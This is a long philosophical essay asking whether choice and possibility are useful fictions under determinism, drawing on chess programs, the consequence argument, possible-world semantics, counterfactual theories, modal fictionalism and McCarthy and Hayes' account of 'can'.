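# Are choice and possibility useful fictions?

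## Whether an act fixed in advance can have alternatives

A person making a decision compares several acts and performs one. The acts she rejects never happen, yet she works out what they would lead to, and she may later regret rejecting one. Philosophers have long disputed what these alternatives are, and the question is harder if the state of the world already settles which act she will perform. One answer is that choice and possibility are useful fictions, which she needs in order to decide but which a complete account of her would leave out. The question belongs to the philosophy of free will and to decision theory, the study of how to choose well. A chess program is a good first example because anyone can inspect how it works.

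Suppose the program has to move and compares three candidates: a knight capture, a bishop retreat and a pawn push. It searches the likely replies to each, scores the resulting positions at 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, and plays the capture. Its code, the position, the clock and the machine's memory together determine all of this. Even a program that uses "random" numbers normally generates them by a fixed rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and Christopher Taylor, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, point out that such a program, restarted from cold, will play the same varied series of games again. A spectator who knows this may still say that the program could have retreated the bishop, but it is not obvious what she is claiming or whether it is true.

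Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. For the program, the code serves as the laws. An option is an act that a decision-maker's model treats as open to her, and the program's model contains three. A counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if some condition that is in fact false were true, such as "if the program had retreated the bishop, it would have lost a pawn". Two of the three lines that the program searches start from a false condition of this kind, because they begin with a move it will never make.

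The spectator is plainly right if "the computer could do x" means that x is a legal option for the computer. The AI researcher David McAllester reads it this way in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), a reply to a reader's question that appeared on a computer science blog. A deterministic calculation can pick from a list of legal moves, so he finds no conflict between having options and being determined. This standard is too easy to meet, though, and one commenter objected that by the same standard a thrown rock has the option of flying left or right and "chooses" by its speed and angle.

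The rock and the program do differ in one respect: nothing inside the rock represents the paths it does not take. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, built a theory on that difference. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, splits the making of a decision into two parts and writes both in a logical notation for actions. The term Result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when the agent does a in situation s. A theory of Result gives the outcome of each act and leaves open which act occurs, so taken alone it is non-deterministic. A further rule closes the gap:

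Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who would have two million dollars after the first act and one million after the second, and who always prefers more wealth to less. Deriving that John performs the first act requires a premise about the second, even though the second never occurs in his history. McAllester misses a consequence McCarthy draws, which is that a program that looked up each move in a table could play exactly the same chess endgame as one that searches, but would have no free will in McCarthy's sense because it would not compare moves. Ken Thompson had built such tables for endings with five or fewer pieces.

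McCarthy has shown how a deterministic process can make use of options. It is a separate question whether the second act was possible for John or was only treated as possible in the calculation. The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, doubts that the chess program has alternatives in any serious sense. He points out that it can be redescribed without mentioning choice, as a function that maps each board configuration to a unique next one. Since that description works just as well and is arguably simpler, he sees no reason to credit the program with free will. He thinks humans are different, because we can rarely explain what people do without mentioning choice.

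The program's opponent cannot use List's redescription anyway. She knows the program's inputs and which moves it may make, but she black-boxes it, meaning that her model leaves out whatever inside the program fixes the move. She does this because she is a bounded reasoner, with limited time, memory and information, and cannot run the search in her head. The program is bounded too, since, as McCarthy stresses, it compares approximate situations and never full states of the world.

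### The consequence argument

Compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, is the majority view among philosophers. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of respondents held it. The best-known case against it is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do. Neither is up to us, so nothing we do is up to us. The same reasoning applies to the chess program. It did not choose its code or the starting position, and these, together with the opponent's replies, determine that it makes the capture.

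Van Inwagen's 1983 version is the most discussed, and *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, a paper in *Dialectica*, sets it out formally. Let P₀ describe the total state of the world at some moment in the distant past, let L be the conjunction of all the laws of nature, and let P be any true statement about what someone does later. "Np" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The box □ means "necessarily", and ⊃ means "if … then". The argument needs two rules of inference. Rule Alpha lets us infer Np from □p, which means that nobody has a choice about a necessary truth. Rule Beta lets us infer Nq from Np and N(p ⊃ q), which means that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about whether q is true if p is, then nobody has a choice about q.

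1. □((P₀ ∧ L) ⊃ P). This is determinism.
2. NP₀. No one has a choice about the distant past.
3. NL. No one has a choice about the laws.
4. □(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), which restates line 1.
5. N(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), from line 4 by Alpha.
6. N(L ⊃ P), from lines 2 and 5 by Beta.
7. NP, from lines 3 and 6 by Beta. No one has a choice about what anyone does.

Most of the dispute over the logic has been about Beta. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Alpha and Beta together license an inference from Np and Nq to N(p and q), and they gave a counterexample to it. Suppose nobody tossed a certain coin, but somebody could have. Nobody could have ensured that it landed heads, so nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, and the same goes for tails. But somebody could have ensured that it landed one way or the other by tossing it, so somebody did have a choice about its landing neither. Van Inwagen conceded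 the point and redefined N. Under the new definition, no one has a choice about p only if p is true in every outcome that anyone could have ensured, with each outcome described as definitely as her power allows. The person with the coin could have ensured at most "heads or tails". That includes the possibility of heads, so it is no longer true that she had no choice about the coin's not landing heads, and the counterexample fails.

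If Beta is repaired, the success of the consequence argument depends on its premises. Some compatibilists dispute these directly. David Lewis, for example, distinguished the ability to break a law of nature from the ability to do something that would require a law to have been broken. Others, including List, hold that more than one act can be possible for an agent even when only one future is physically possible.

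If the argument is sound, a deterministic agent has no say over what she does. She still has to decide, though, and she will do so by comparing acts. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a paper on decision theory, raises a problem for such comparisons without mentioning freedom. It describes a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, and it is unclear what "would happen" if it selected another.

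Line 1 fails if physics leaves some events undetermined. If a Geiger counter let radioactive decay pick among the chess program's three moves, the retreat really might happen. But the scores would no longer affect the choice, and the program would play its worst candidate about a third of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, remarks in the blog post *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) that someone who decided at random could scarcely be said to be in control. If the counter were used only to break ties, the scores would still rule out worse moves, but chance would operate only where the program has no reason to prefer one move to another.

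Information Philosopher defends a more careful arrangement, in which chance helps generate the considerations and a determined process selects among them. The program might then find a sacrifice that no earlier state of the world had guaranteed it would find, so the game would not be settled from the start. But once the candidates and their scores are in place, the selection is as fixed as before, and the spectator's question about the rejected moves remains. Chance alone therefore does not supply choice. Libertarians, who hold that free will exists and needs an undetermined world, still need to explain how the agent settles what physics leaves open.

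### From ignorance to fiction

The fiction answer starts from the agent's ignorance of what she will do. It runs in five steps:

1. The full detail of an agent and her surroundings fixes the act she will perform.
2. She cannot infer that act from the detail before she acts.
3. So she models herself as a box whose output is open.
4. Her alternatives are the outputs that this model allows.
5. So choice and possibility belong to the description, and are useful fictions.

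"Fiction" has a technical sense here. Fictionalism about a way of talking is the view that it is worth keeping even though its claims are not literally true.

The first step is determinism again, applied to one agent. The second is more plausible than it can sound, because there are several reasons to doubt that knowing enough of the detail would yield the answer. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael considers the all-knowing intelligence that Laplace imagined, which could predict the whole history of a deterministic universe from the positions and momenta of its particles. She confronts this intelligence with a device built to act counter to any prediction revealed to it. Such a device is physically possible, and it poses a problem for any predictor that has to announce its forecast. Dennett (1992), *Two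 Black Boxes*, makes a different point with a fable. Its scientists can trace every causal step by which a given string of bits turns on a red, green or amber light, but they still find no way to predict what a new string will do.

Yudkowsky's reason applies most directly to a chooser. A procedure that decides by comparing the consequences of its possible outputs has to treat each one in turn as the actual output, because, as Yudkowsky points out, it can't identify the actual one until it has finished running. A programmer couldn't skip the comparison by having the procedure output the right action immediately, since the procedure is needed to find that action.

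Yudkowsky also supplies something close to the third and fourth steps. A simple planning program lists the states it can get to from its starting state and labels them "reachable". It has to give its own basic actions that label from the outset, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains run a planner of this kind, and that the label feels from the inside like "I can do that". On his view possibility is "in the mind", much as the 50% chance of heads is in the mind of someone who has not looked at a coin that has already landed. He challenges the reader to say which arrangement of quarks makes it true that there could have been four apples on a table that holds three.

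Spinoza made a similar argument in the *Ethics* (1677), where he wrote that people think themselves free because they are aware of their actions and ignorant of the causes that determine them. His remark contains the first step and a version of the second, but he means ignorance of causes, which study might remove, whereas the five-step argument requires the agent to be ignorant of the outcome for as long as she deliberates. Ignorance is also not enough to explain the feeling of freedom. Most people know very little about what controls their digestion, yet they do not feel free to choose whether to digest. In *The Ultimate Source*, the sequel to his post, Yudkowsky traces the feeling to the combination of not knowing which decision one will make and having the options labelled as reachable. He notes that "I could have a heart attack at any time" expresses uncertainty and is a very different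 claim from "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to". The fourth step must therefore count an output as an option only if the agent cannot rule it out and her model makes it depend on what she prefers.

With that amendment, the first four steps look defensible, at least for an agent in a deterministic world. The fifth does not follow from them, because they explain how a model with options in it arises and why a bounded reasoner would need one, but not when a feature of a description counts as unreal. Yudkowsky accepts something like the first four steps without taking the fifth. He regards "I could jump off the cliff" as true, provided that "could" means reachable. Galeazzi and Rendsvig (2022) illustrate the fifth step in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*. They argue that if an agent's alternatives are just the futures that her information does not rule out, free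 will is an "epistemic illusion", because "there is but one alternative, be this known or not". They present this as an unwelcome reading of List's theory, one that List would not accept.

One way to complete the argument is to assume that anything missing from the complete description is unreal, but that assumption would make software unreal too. A complete physical description of a computer mentions currents in microchips but not software, and hardly anyone concludes that software is a fiction. List uses this example to argue that a correct low-level description does not make a higher-level one incorrect. A strict reductionist could keep the assumption, but she would have to deny the reality of much besides choice.

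A narrower premise is more plausible, namely that a feature is unreal if it is in the description only because the describer is ignorant. The 50% chance of the landed coin seems to depend on ignorance in this way, but options do so only in part. An engineer who has the chess program's full code and the position knows that it will play the capture, so for her the retreat is no longer open in the sense of undecided. She can still find the three candidates and their scores in the machine's memory, and she can correctly say that the program would have played the retreat if it had scored 0.7. Full knowledge removes the openness but leaves the candidates and the move's dependence on their scores. The fiction answer and its rivals disagree about whether what is left counts as an alternative.

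Some of those rivals hold that alternatives are real, so that more than one act is possible for the agent when she decides, whatever she knows. Others could hold that alternatives are conventional, and that a rule or shared practice determines what counts as an option, much as the rules of chess do on McAllester's reading. A merely pragmatic view keeps a model that includes options because it leads to good decisions, and denies that there is any further truth about the options.

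## What possible-world semantics does and what the worlds are

Anyone who asks whether the chess program could have retreated its bishop needs an account of what would make the answer yes. Philosophers and logicians mostly use one that Saul Kripke worked out around 1960. Its basic notion is the possible world, a complete way things could be. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, a record of which simple statements are true at each, and an accessibility relation, which settles which worlds count as possible from the standpoint of which others. Two rules then cover claims about possibility:

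- "Possibly p" is true at a world w if p is true at some world accessible from w.
- "Necessarily p" is true at w if p is true at every world accessible from w.

Possibility and necessity can each be defined in terms of the other, since p is possible exactly when its falsehood is not necessary. The accessibility relation determines which kind of possibility is meant. For instance, if the accessible worlds are those that obey our laws of nature, "possibly p" means that p is consistent with those laws.

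List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, points out that any decision tree already contains a model of this kind. Each path through the tree, from start to finish, is a world. At a given decision node, one path is accessible from another if the two share the route up to that node. Suppose Ada decides in the morning whether to drive to work or take the train, and decides at five o'clock whether to go home or see a film. Her tree has two steps and four worlds:

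| World | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | drives | goes home |
| w₂ | drives | sees a film |
| w₃ | takes the train | goes home |
| w₄ | takes the train | sees a film |

Suppose that Ada drives and goes home, so that w₁ is the actual world, and take the claims "possibly, Ada sees a film" and "possibly, Ada takes the train". At the morning node the paths have not yet diverged, so all four worlds are accessible and both claims are true. At the evening node only w₁ and w₂ are accessible, because only they share the route she has taken. The film claim is still true, because she sees one at w₂, but the train claim is now false, and "necessarily, Ada drives" is true. English speakers mark the difference with tense. At five o'clock Ada *can* see a film, and she *could have* taken the train, which means that taking it was possible at an earlier node.

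At any one node, the relation sorts the paths into groups, and every path in a group is accessible from every other path in that group. Logicians call the resulting logic S5. In S5, whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Seeing the film therefore counts as possible at the evening node both on w₁, where Ada goes home, and on w₂, where she sees it, so the fact that she goes home on w₁ is not evidence that she had to.

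List uses the model to distinguish what is possible from what is rational. If the film is dull, going home may be the only rational continuation, but it is still one of two possible ones. If only one path were possible from the outset, the question of which path is rational would be trivial. This fairly describes what decision theorists assume when they draw a tree, but it doesn't establish that the assumption is true, since w₂ is in the model only because someone drew that branch. A determinist who thinks that the state of Ada's brain at five o'clock fixes her going home could draw a tree with a single path. Kripke's rules would apply equally well to that tree, and would make "possibly, Ada sees a film" false.

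### "Can" and the facts in view

The linguist Angelika Kratzer built this dependence into the meaning of words such as "can" and "must". On her account, a speaker who uses one of these words relies on a modal base, which is a set of facts the speaker has in mind but usually doesn't state. "Ada can see a film" is true if her seeing a film is compatible with those facts. In terms of worlds, it is true if there is a world where all of the facts hold and Ada sees a film.

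David Lewis gave the best-known example in an essay on time travel. Unlike an ape, Lewis had a larynx and nervous system that allowed him to speak Finnish, but he had never learned the language. He could therefore speak Finnish relative to the facts about his anatomy, but not relative to a longer list of facts that included his education. Adding facts to the list can only rule out worlds, so an act that is impossible relative to a short list stays impossible when the list is extended.

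Ada's evening works the same way. Relative to the facts that the cinema is open, she has the money and nobody expects her at home, she can see a film. A longer list of facts also includes the laws of nature and the microstate (the complete physical state) of Ada and her surroundings. If determinism is true, this list is compatible only with her going home, so relative to it she can't see the film.

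A defender of the consequence argument and an ordinary speaker may therefore both be right, each relative to a different list of facts. The defender will answer that only the complete list is relevant when we ask what was up to Ada. Lewis accused fatalists of a similar move, in which they passed off facts about the future as facts about the past and so added them to the list. His complaint is weaker against the determinist, because the state of Ada's brain at five o'clock really is past by the time she gets home. Kratzer's account leaves open which list matters for choice. But "can" may still express a real fact even though its truth depends on a list. Similarly, Oslo is north of Berlin and south of Tromsø, and its position is real even though we have to mention another city to state it.

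### Counterfactuals and the closest worlds

To choose, Ada needs to know what would happen if she saw the film, as well as that she can see it. Robert Stalnaker and Lewis extended possible-world semantics to cover claims about what would happen. Stalnaker began from Frank Ramsey's suggestion that people assess an "if" statement by adding the supposition to their beliefs, adjusting the rest to keep them consistent, and seeing whether the conclusion follows. In Stalnaker's account, a possible world replaces the adjusted beliefs. In simplified form, the rule is that "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C is true at the worlds most similar to the actual one among those where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the rule makes every counterfactual that begins with A true by default.

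The rule explains why adding a condition to a counterfactual can make it false. Perhaps Ada would have been on time if she had taken the train. It does not follow that she would have been on time if she had taken it and it had broken down, because the closest worlds where she takes the train are not ones where it breaks down.

Stalnaker assumed that exactly one world is closest, and Lewis allowed ties. For example, a world where the composers Bizet and Verdi are both French seems no closer than one where they are both Italian. Lewis counted both "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would have been French" and "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would have been Italian" as false, whereas Stalnaker came to regard each as indeterminate.

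Whether Ada would have gone home if she had taken the train depends heavily on how we judge similarity between worlds. The world w₃ matches the actual one in what she does in the evening, so it looks closer than w₄. But if the cinema is inside the station and she can rarely walk past it without going in, anyone who knows her would predict w₄.

The philosopher Alan Hájek builds his attack on the whole approach around cases like this in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025). One of his examples is a traveller who arrives a minute early for an appointment. The world most like ours in which she gets lost is one where she gets lost very briefly, so the rule implies that if she had got lost, she would have been on time. Yet most ways of getting lost on that journey might have made her very late. Kit Fine raised a more famous case in 1975. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would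 have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, but a world where the mechanism fails and life goes on as usual is far more like ours than one destroyed by war.

Lewis replied to Fine with a ranked list of what counts towards similarity. Avoiding large violations of natural law comes first, and exact match with actual history over as large a region as possible comes second. Hájek thinks this second item leads to absurdity. He did not click his fingers at any time last year. The later he imagines a click, the more of the year matches what actually happened, so the ranking implies that if he had clicked them, he would have done so at midnight on New Year's Eve. It also implies that if a radioactive atom that did not decay last year had decayed, it would have done so in the final second, although that second had the lowest chance of containing the decay.

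Hájek's other main objection is that any rule that uses only the top-ranked worlds ignores worlds that ought to count, so replacing similarity with a different ordering would not help. One example is "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". If Rome is easier to get to, the closest worlds where we are in either city are worlds where we are in Rome, so the sentence is true under such a rule. Nearly everyone Hájek asked thought it was false, because Baghdad is not in Italy.

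The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* sets out how defenders of the rule answer this. If Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis in the Second World War, it would presumably have joined the Axis. It does not follow that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis, so a counterfactual with "or" does not always apply to each case separately. The defenders hold that it does so only when speakers assume that either case might have come about. Hájek replies that he needs no general principle about "or", because the falsehood of the Rome sentence is enough for him.

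Hájek would replace similarity with chance. On his account, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when the chance of C given A was 1 at a time shortly, but not too shortly, before A would have happened. By this standard, "If I had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" is false, because there was a tiny chance that a freak updraft would have held it up or someone would have caught it. Hájek accepts that most of the counterfactuals people assert are strictly false, and says they are appealing because they are nearly true. Hannes Leitgeb, who also bases counterfactuals on chance, avoids this result by requiring only that the chance be very high.

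Untossed coins are awkward for Hájek as well. Most speakers say there is a 50% probability that a fair coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, which is strange if the counterfactual is simply false. Stalnaker's supporters add the 50% for heads to the 50% for tails and conclude that one of the two counterfactuals must be true. Hájek instead reads the 50% as the chance of heads given a toss. His reading is more useful to someone making a decision, because she wants to know how probable the results of each act are.

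Some evidence counts against both accounts. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion asked people about a light that is on exactly when two switches are in the same position, with both switches currently up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people were much more willing to accept that the light would be off if either switch were down than that it would be off if the switches weren't both up. The two suppositions are logically equivalent, so they pick out the same closest worlds and, if assessed at the same time, give the same conditional chances.

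Hájek cannot avoid the question of alternatives by appealing to chance either. He holds that a counterfactual presupposes that its supposition was a live possibility, with a chance above zero. If determinism is true and we take all the detail into account, the chance that Ada would see the film was zero. Hájek wants to allow for chances in a deterministic world. He quotes Dorothy Edgington's remark that "you had tossed the coin" leaves open exactly how you tossed it, and that no definite result follows until someone fills in the detail. But such a chance depends on a description that omits detail, so whether Ada's alternative was live depends on whether that kind of description can state a fact about what was open to her.

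### What the worlds are

In Ada's tree, the worlds are only paths in a diagram, and drawing them doesn't commit anyone to the existence of other universes. But metaphysicians want to know what in reality makes a claim of possibility true, so it matters to them what a world is.

Lewis took worlds to be universes as real and physical as ours. Pruss (2001), in *The Actual and the Possible*, calls this view extreme modal realism. A world is the largest collection of things that space and time connect to one another, and every way a universe could have been is a way some universe is. "Actual" works like "here", because each speaker uses it for the universe she is in. Ada exists only in this one. It is true that she could have seen the film because a counterpart of hers, someone who resembles her closely enough in the relevant respects, sees a film in another universe. Lewis's main argument was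 that the theory is useful. It explains possibility in terms of what exists, without relying on an unexplained "could".

Philosophers who follow Kripke object that what somebody else does is at most evidence of what Ada could do. Kripke's example was Hubert Humphrey, who lost a presidential election and cared that *he* might have won, not that a similar man won in another world. This objection is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Fictionalism* (2002) reports that Gideon Rosen pointed out that Humphrey can care about a fact without knowing its correct analysis, and that Lewis thought the same objection applied to any theory that explains possibility by worlds.

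Pruss raises a different objection, about prediction. Suppose someone knows only that a certain world's past matches ours exactly. She can't infer that gravity will still hold there tomorrow, because gravity fails tomorrow in at least as many worlds with that past as it holds in. Now she learns that the world is the actual one. If "actual" works like "here", she has learned only where she is, and that can't justify a prediction she couldn't make before. So on Lewis's view we would have no reason to expect a glass to fall if we dropped it tomorrow. But Lewis's opponents may not do any better. If actuality were a special property that only one world had, learning that a world had it would still seem to tell us nothing about gravity. The difficulty may then be the problem of induction, which everyone faces.

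Most philosophers who believe in worlds take them to be abstract representations, such as complete and consistent sets of propositions. Robert Adams and Alvin Plantinga developed versions of this view. All these representations exist, and exactly one is correct. This is much easier to believe than Lewis's theory, but it explains less. A set that includes both "Ada drives" and "Ada does not drive" is not a world. The obvious reason is that its members *could not* all be true together, but that reason makes possibility part of the definition of a world.

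### The fiction of many worlds

Rosen's proposal was to talk as Lewis does without believing him. Rosen (1995), in *Modal Fictionalism Fixed*, restates the idea, which he had published five years earlier. Let PW be Lewis's theory of many worlds, treated as a story. For any claim P about what is possible or necessary, let P* be Lewis's translation of it into talk of worlds. The fictionalist then holds that

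P is true if and only if, according to PW, P*.

Blue swans are possible because, according to PW, some world contains blue swans. This can be true according to PW although there is no such world, just as it can be true that, according to Conan Doyle's stories, a detective lives in Baker Street although none does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Persisting Problem For Fictionalism About Possible Worlds* describes the attraction of this view as letting philosophers keep using worlds in their reasoning without having to believe in them.

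In 1993 Stuart Brock and Rosen himself independently published an argument that the proposal refutes itself. In Brock's version it runs:

1. According to PW, it is true at every world that there are many worlds.
2. By the fictionalist's own rule, whatever is true at every world according to PW is necessary.
3. So, necessarily, there are many worlds.
4. Whatever is necessary is true, so there are many worlds.

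The fictionalist would then have to believe in the worlds that she set out to avoid.

Harold Noonan found the reply that Rosen accepted, which depends on how "at every world" affects the words that follow it. Under the translation scheme in Lewis's 1968 paper, "at world w, there are many worlds" means that many worlds are *in* w. According to PW, no world contains other worlds, so line 1 is false and the argument fails. Rosen adopted this scheme as a repair, but he did not agree that his original proposal had been safe all along, since he had relied on Lewis's later, looser way of translating. Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit tried instead to rewrite the rule that links necessity to the fiction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges their attempts unsuccessful. Noonan's repair has critics too, but the objection still looks like a reason to state the view carefully rather than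 to give it up.

One consequence of the repair is that "there could have been more than one world" comes out false under the 1968 scheme. Since a world in Lewis's sense is a universe, this means there could not have been two universes. Rosen found this hard to accept because he thought philosophers should not decide by reasoning alone how many universes there are. He offered a second story, which allows a world to contain several disconnected universes and leaves the relation that unites a world's parts undefined.

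The repair also makes PW necessarily false, and Bob Hale objects to this. If "according to PW, P*" means "if PW were true, P* would be true", then the Stalnaker–Lewis rule makes every such sentence true by default, and anything turns out to be possible. Rosen answers that he never defined the phrase that way. He also thinks the rule is probably wrong about some counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with impossible suppositions. He grants that we may be unable to make sense of suppositions that break the laws of logic, but people do discriminate among those that are only mathematically or metaphysically impossible. For example, it seems right that if arithmetic were inconsistent, set theory would be too, but not that Paris would be in Spain.

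Liggins (2008), in *Modal fictionalism and possible-worlds discourse*, thinks these technical disputes have distracted attention from a more basic fault. He argues that modal fictionalism, as philosophers usually explain it, fails to resolve the tension that led them to it, though he believes a neglected part of the view can fix this.

How much the fiction has to explain matters more for the question of choice. Strong fictionalism, as Rosen calls it, makes the truth of "blue swans are possible" depend on the story. That is hard to believe, since blue swans would have been possible even if nobody had ever told any stories. Andrea Sauchelli adds the case of Caesar, who wondered whether he could cross the Rubicon without ever having come across a theory of worlds. Timid fictionalism reverses the dependence, so that a good story is one that fits the facts about possibility. It avoids both objections,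 but only because it no longer explains what possibility is.

### Possibility without worlds

Other philosophers explain necessity without appealing to possible worlds, real or fictional. Theodore Sider has defended a form of conventionalism. On his view, necessary truths are those of certain kinds, such as logic and mathematics, which we group under one label by convention. The convention makes the truth that 2 + 2 = 4 count as necessary, but does not make it true. Amie Thomasson's normativism goes further and denies that claims of necessity are descriptions. In *Towards a Unified Normativist Theory of the Natural Modalities*, Roberts (2014) summarises Thomasson's view as holding that claims of metaphysical necessity express semantic norms. Someone who asserts that bachelors are necessarily unmarried is conveying a rule for using the word "bachelor".

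Neither view has much to do with Ada. Both concern the broadest kind of possibility, and no convention about mathematics or rule for using words prevents her from going to the cinema. Someone could accept Sider's account of necessity and still think that what Ada was able to do at five o'clock doesn't depend on convention.

Roberts proposes a normativism about counterfactuals, which comes closer to decision-making. He compares "If you were to drop that glass on this stone floor, it would break" with the claim that dropping it there is an excellent method for breaking it. People who accept one will nearly always accept the other. Roberts tries out the idea that the counterfactual is true *because* the method is good, whereas most philosophers would explain it the other way round. One of his reasons comes from a puzzle about causes. If people who buy expensive running shoes every year have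 healthier hearts, but the shoes don't make them healthier, then buying shoes is a bad way to look after one's heart. Yet such a buyer wants a healthy heart, and it is unclear why she should also care about causing it. The puzzle disappears if a cause simply *is* a good means to an effect.

Roberts notes that his theory could not undermine freedom, whatever the laws turned out to be, because it derives laws and counterfactuals from norms about what to do, and such norms presuppose agents. But someone who doubts that Ada had any options will also doubt that there were norms about which one she should take. Because the theory assumes agency, it can't be used to defend agency.

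Lewis, Plantinga, Rosen and Sider disagree about possible worlds, but they can all accept that Ada could have seen a film. Of the four, only Lewis needs a universe where somebody like her sees one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a modal fictionalist, such as Rosen, normally rejects "there is a possible world with a species of tail-less kangaroo" but accepts "there could have been such a species". A person can therefore deny that worlds exist and still hold that claims of possibility are literally true. Fictionalism about choice is a different view, because it would have to deny that "Ada could have seen a film" is literally true.

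According to the encyclopedia, hardly anyone defends this more radical kind of fictionalism. It also has a logical problem. A fictionalist can't reject every claim about possibility and necessity as false, because if "possibly, Ada sees a film" is false, then "necessarily, she does not" is true. The least a fictionalist can accept is that whatever happens is possible and nothing else is. But then Ada *had* to go home, which is also a claim about necessity, and its truth depends on which facts we consider.

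## How treating the agent as a black box produces options

Whether Ada could have seen the film depends on which facts we hold fixed. One natural choice is to keep the facts about her surroundings and leave out whatever inside her determines what she does. Long before McCarthy wrote about greedy John, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) turned this kind of black-boxing into a definition of "can" in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy wanted programs that decide what to do by working out the results of the actions they can perform. Such a program needs an exact sense of "can" that gives it alternatives even though it is a deterministic machine.

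### Cutting the wire

McCarthy and Hayes represent the world as a network of automata, which are simple machines that send one another signals. A machine's present state fixes the signals it sends, and its next state depends on its present state and the signals it receives. If nothing enters from outside, the starting states determine the whole future. To find out what a machine p can do in a situation s, we replace the lines leaving p with free input lines, so that the inside of p no longer matters. Then can(p, π, s) holds if some sequence of signals on the free lines would eventually put the network into a state where the condition π is true.

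Suppose a controller is wired to a door that opens when it receives a 1. The controller's code makes it always send 0, so the door never opens. If we cut the wire and send the door a 1 ourselves, it opens. The controller therefore can open the door, although it never will. If we then bolt the door so that no sequence of signals will open it, the controller can't open it, even though its code hasn't changed.

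McCarthy and Hayes's own example has three machines, which all start in state 0. Machine 2's state is a running total. At each step it adds the signal from machine 1 and twice the signal from machine 3. Machine 1 sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step, while machine 3 always sends 0, so the total runs 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never 1. But if machine 1 had sent a 1 at the first step, the total would have been 1, so machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1. Machine 3 cannot, because no signal is negative and the 2 from machine 1 takes the total past 1 whatever machine 3 sends. McCarthy (2000) returned to the example and added that machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1 "but won't".

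On this definition, what a machine can do depends on its place in the network, not its own character. Signals from outside the network complicate the definition. Suppose a passer-by sets a panel to A or B, and the door opens if the first code it receives matches the panel but jams if it doesn't. No single sequence of outputs works for both settings, so if we require one that does, the controller can't open the door. On a second definition, it is enough that a machine in the controller's place could read the setting and send the right code. If a wire runs from the panel to the controller, then even a controller that ignores the panel can open the door in this sense. McCarthy and Hayes did not know which definition was better, and McCarthy later expected both to be useful.

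The same cut gives some counterfactuals a meaning. To assess "if I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit", we take the state of the world at that time, cut the connection where the nerves leave the speaker's head, and put in the signals for striking a match. We can then calculate whether the match lights, which depends on such things as whether it was wet. This method doesn't require ranking whole worlds by their similarity to ours. McCarthy and Hayes wanted counterfactuals of this kind so that a program could learn from its mistakes.

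The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the same operation central to causal modelling, most fully in his book *Causality* (2000). In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects, and an equation determines each variable's value from the values of its causes. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x. It deletes X's equation and the arrows into X, and leaves every other equation unchanged. In these terms, if X is the controller's signal, the controller can open the door if do(X = x) opens it for some value x.

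Intervening on a signal is different from observing it. Suppose the controller sends 0 because the building has closed, and the closure also keeps an alarm armed. Someone who sees a 1 on the wire should infer that the building has reopened and the alarm is disarmed. If she instead puts a 1 on the wire herself, the building stays closed, so the door opens and the alarm rings. In Pearl's notation, the probability that the alarm rings given X = 1 is 0, but the probability given do(X = 1) is 1.

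People normally evaluate options by intervention. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes Jack, who can take a bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. But when we evaluate that option, we suppose that he hires it with the wealth he actually has, so nobody concludes that he should hire it because he would then be rich. If determinism is true, either the past or the laws would have to differ for Jack to hire the limousine, and philosophers disagree about which to hold fixed. We can use a causal model without settling this, because the intervention drops the equation for his choice.

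Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which he introduced in 2020, do without wires and arrows. A frame consists of a set of ways the agent could be, a set of ways the environment could be, and a rule that assigns a world to each pair. For the controller and the bolt, it looks like this:

| | Bolt off | Bolt on |
|---|---|---|
| Controller sends 0 | door shut | door shut |
| Controller sends 1 | door open | door shut |

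An agent can ensure a result if some row has that result in every column. The controller can ensure that the door stays shut, by sending 0, but it can't ensure that the door opens. McCarthy and Hayes ask about one situation at a time, which amounts to choosing a column first, so in their sense the controller can open the door when the bolt is off.

Given the controller's code, the second row never occurs. An engineer who has read the code might draw a table with only the first row, in which the controller has no alternative, without making a mathematical mistake. The second row is there because whoever drew the table ignored the code, but they can't choose its entries. They would have to examine the door and the bolt to find out whether the door opens on a 1.

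### The program's model of its own moves

An observer can use the cut to work out what a machine can achieve. McCarthy calls this the external aspect of free will and distinguishes it from the introspective aspect, which is the machine's knowledge of what it can achieve. The door controller has only the external aspect. A machine that decides by reasoning also needs the introspective aspect, and McCarthy and Hayes argue that the same sense of "can" suits such a machine. Since it does not yet know what it will do, it may reasonably suppose that it can do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

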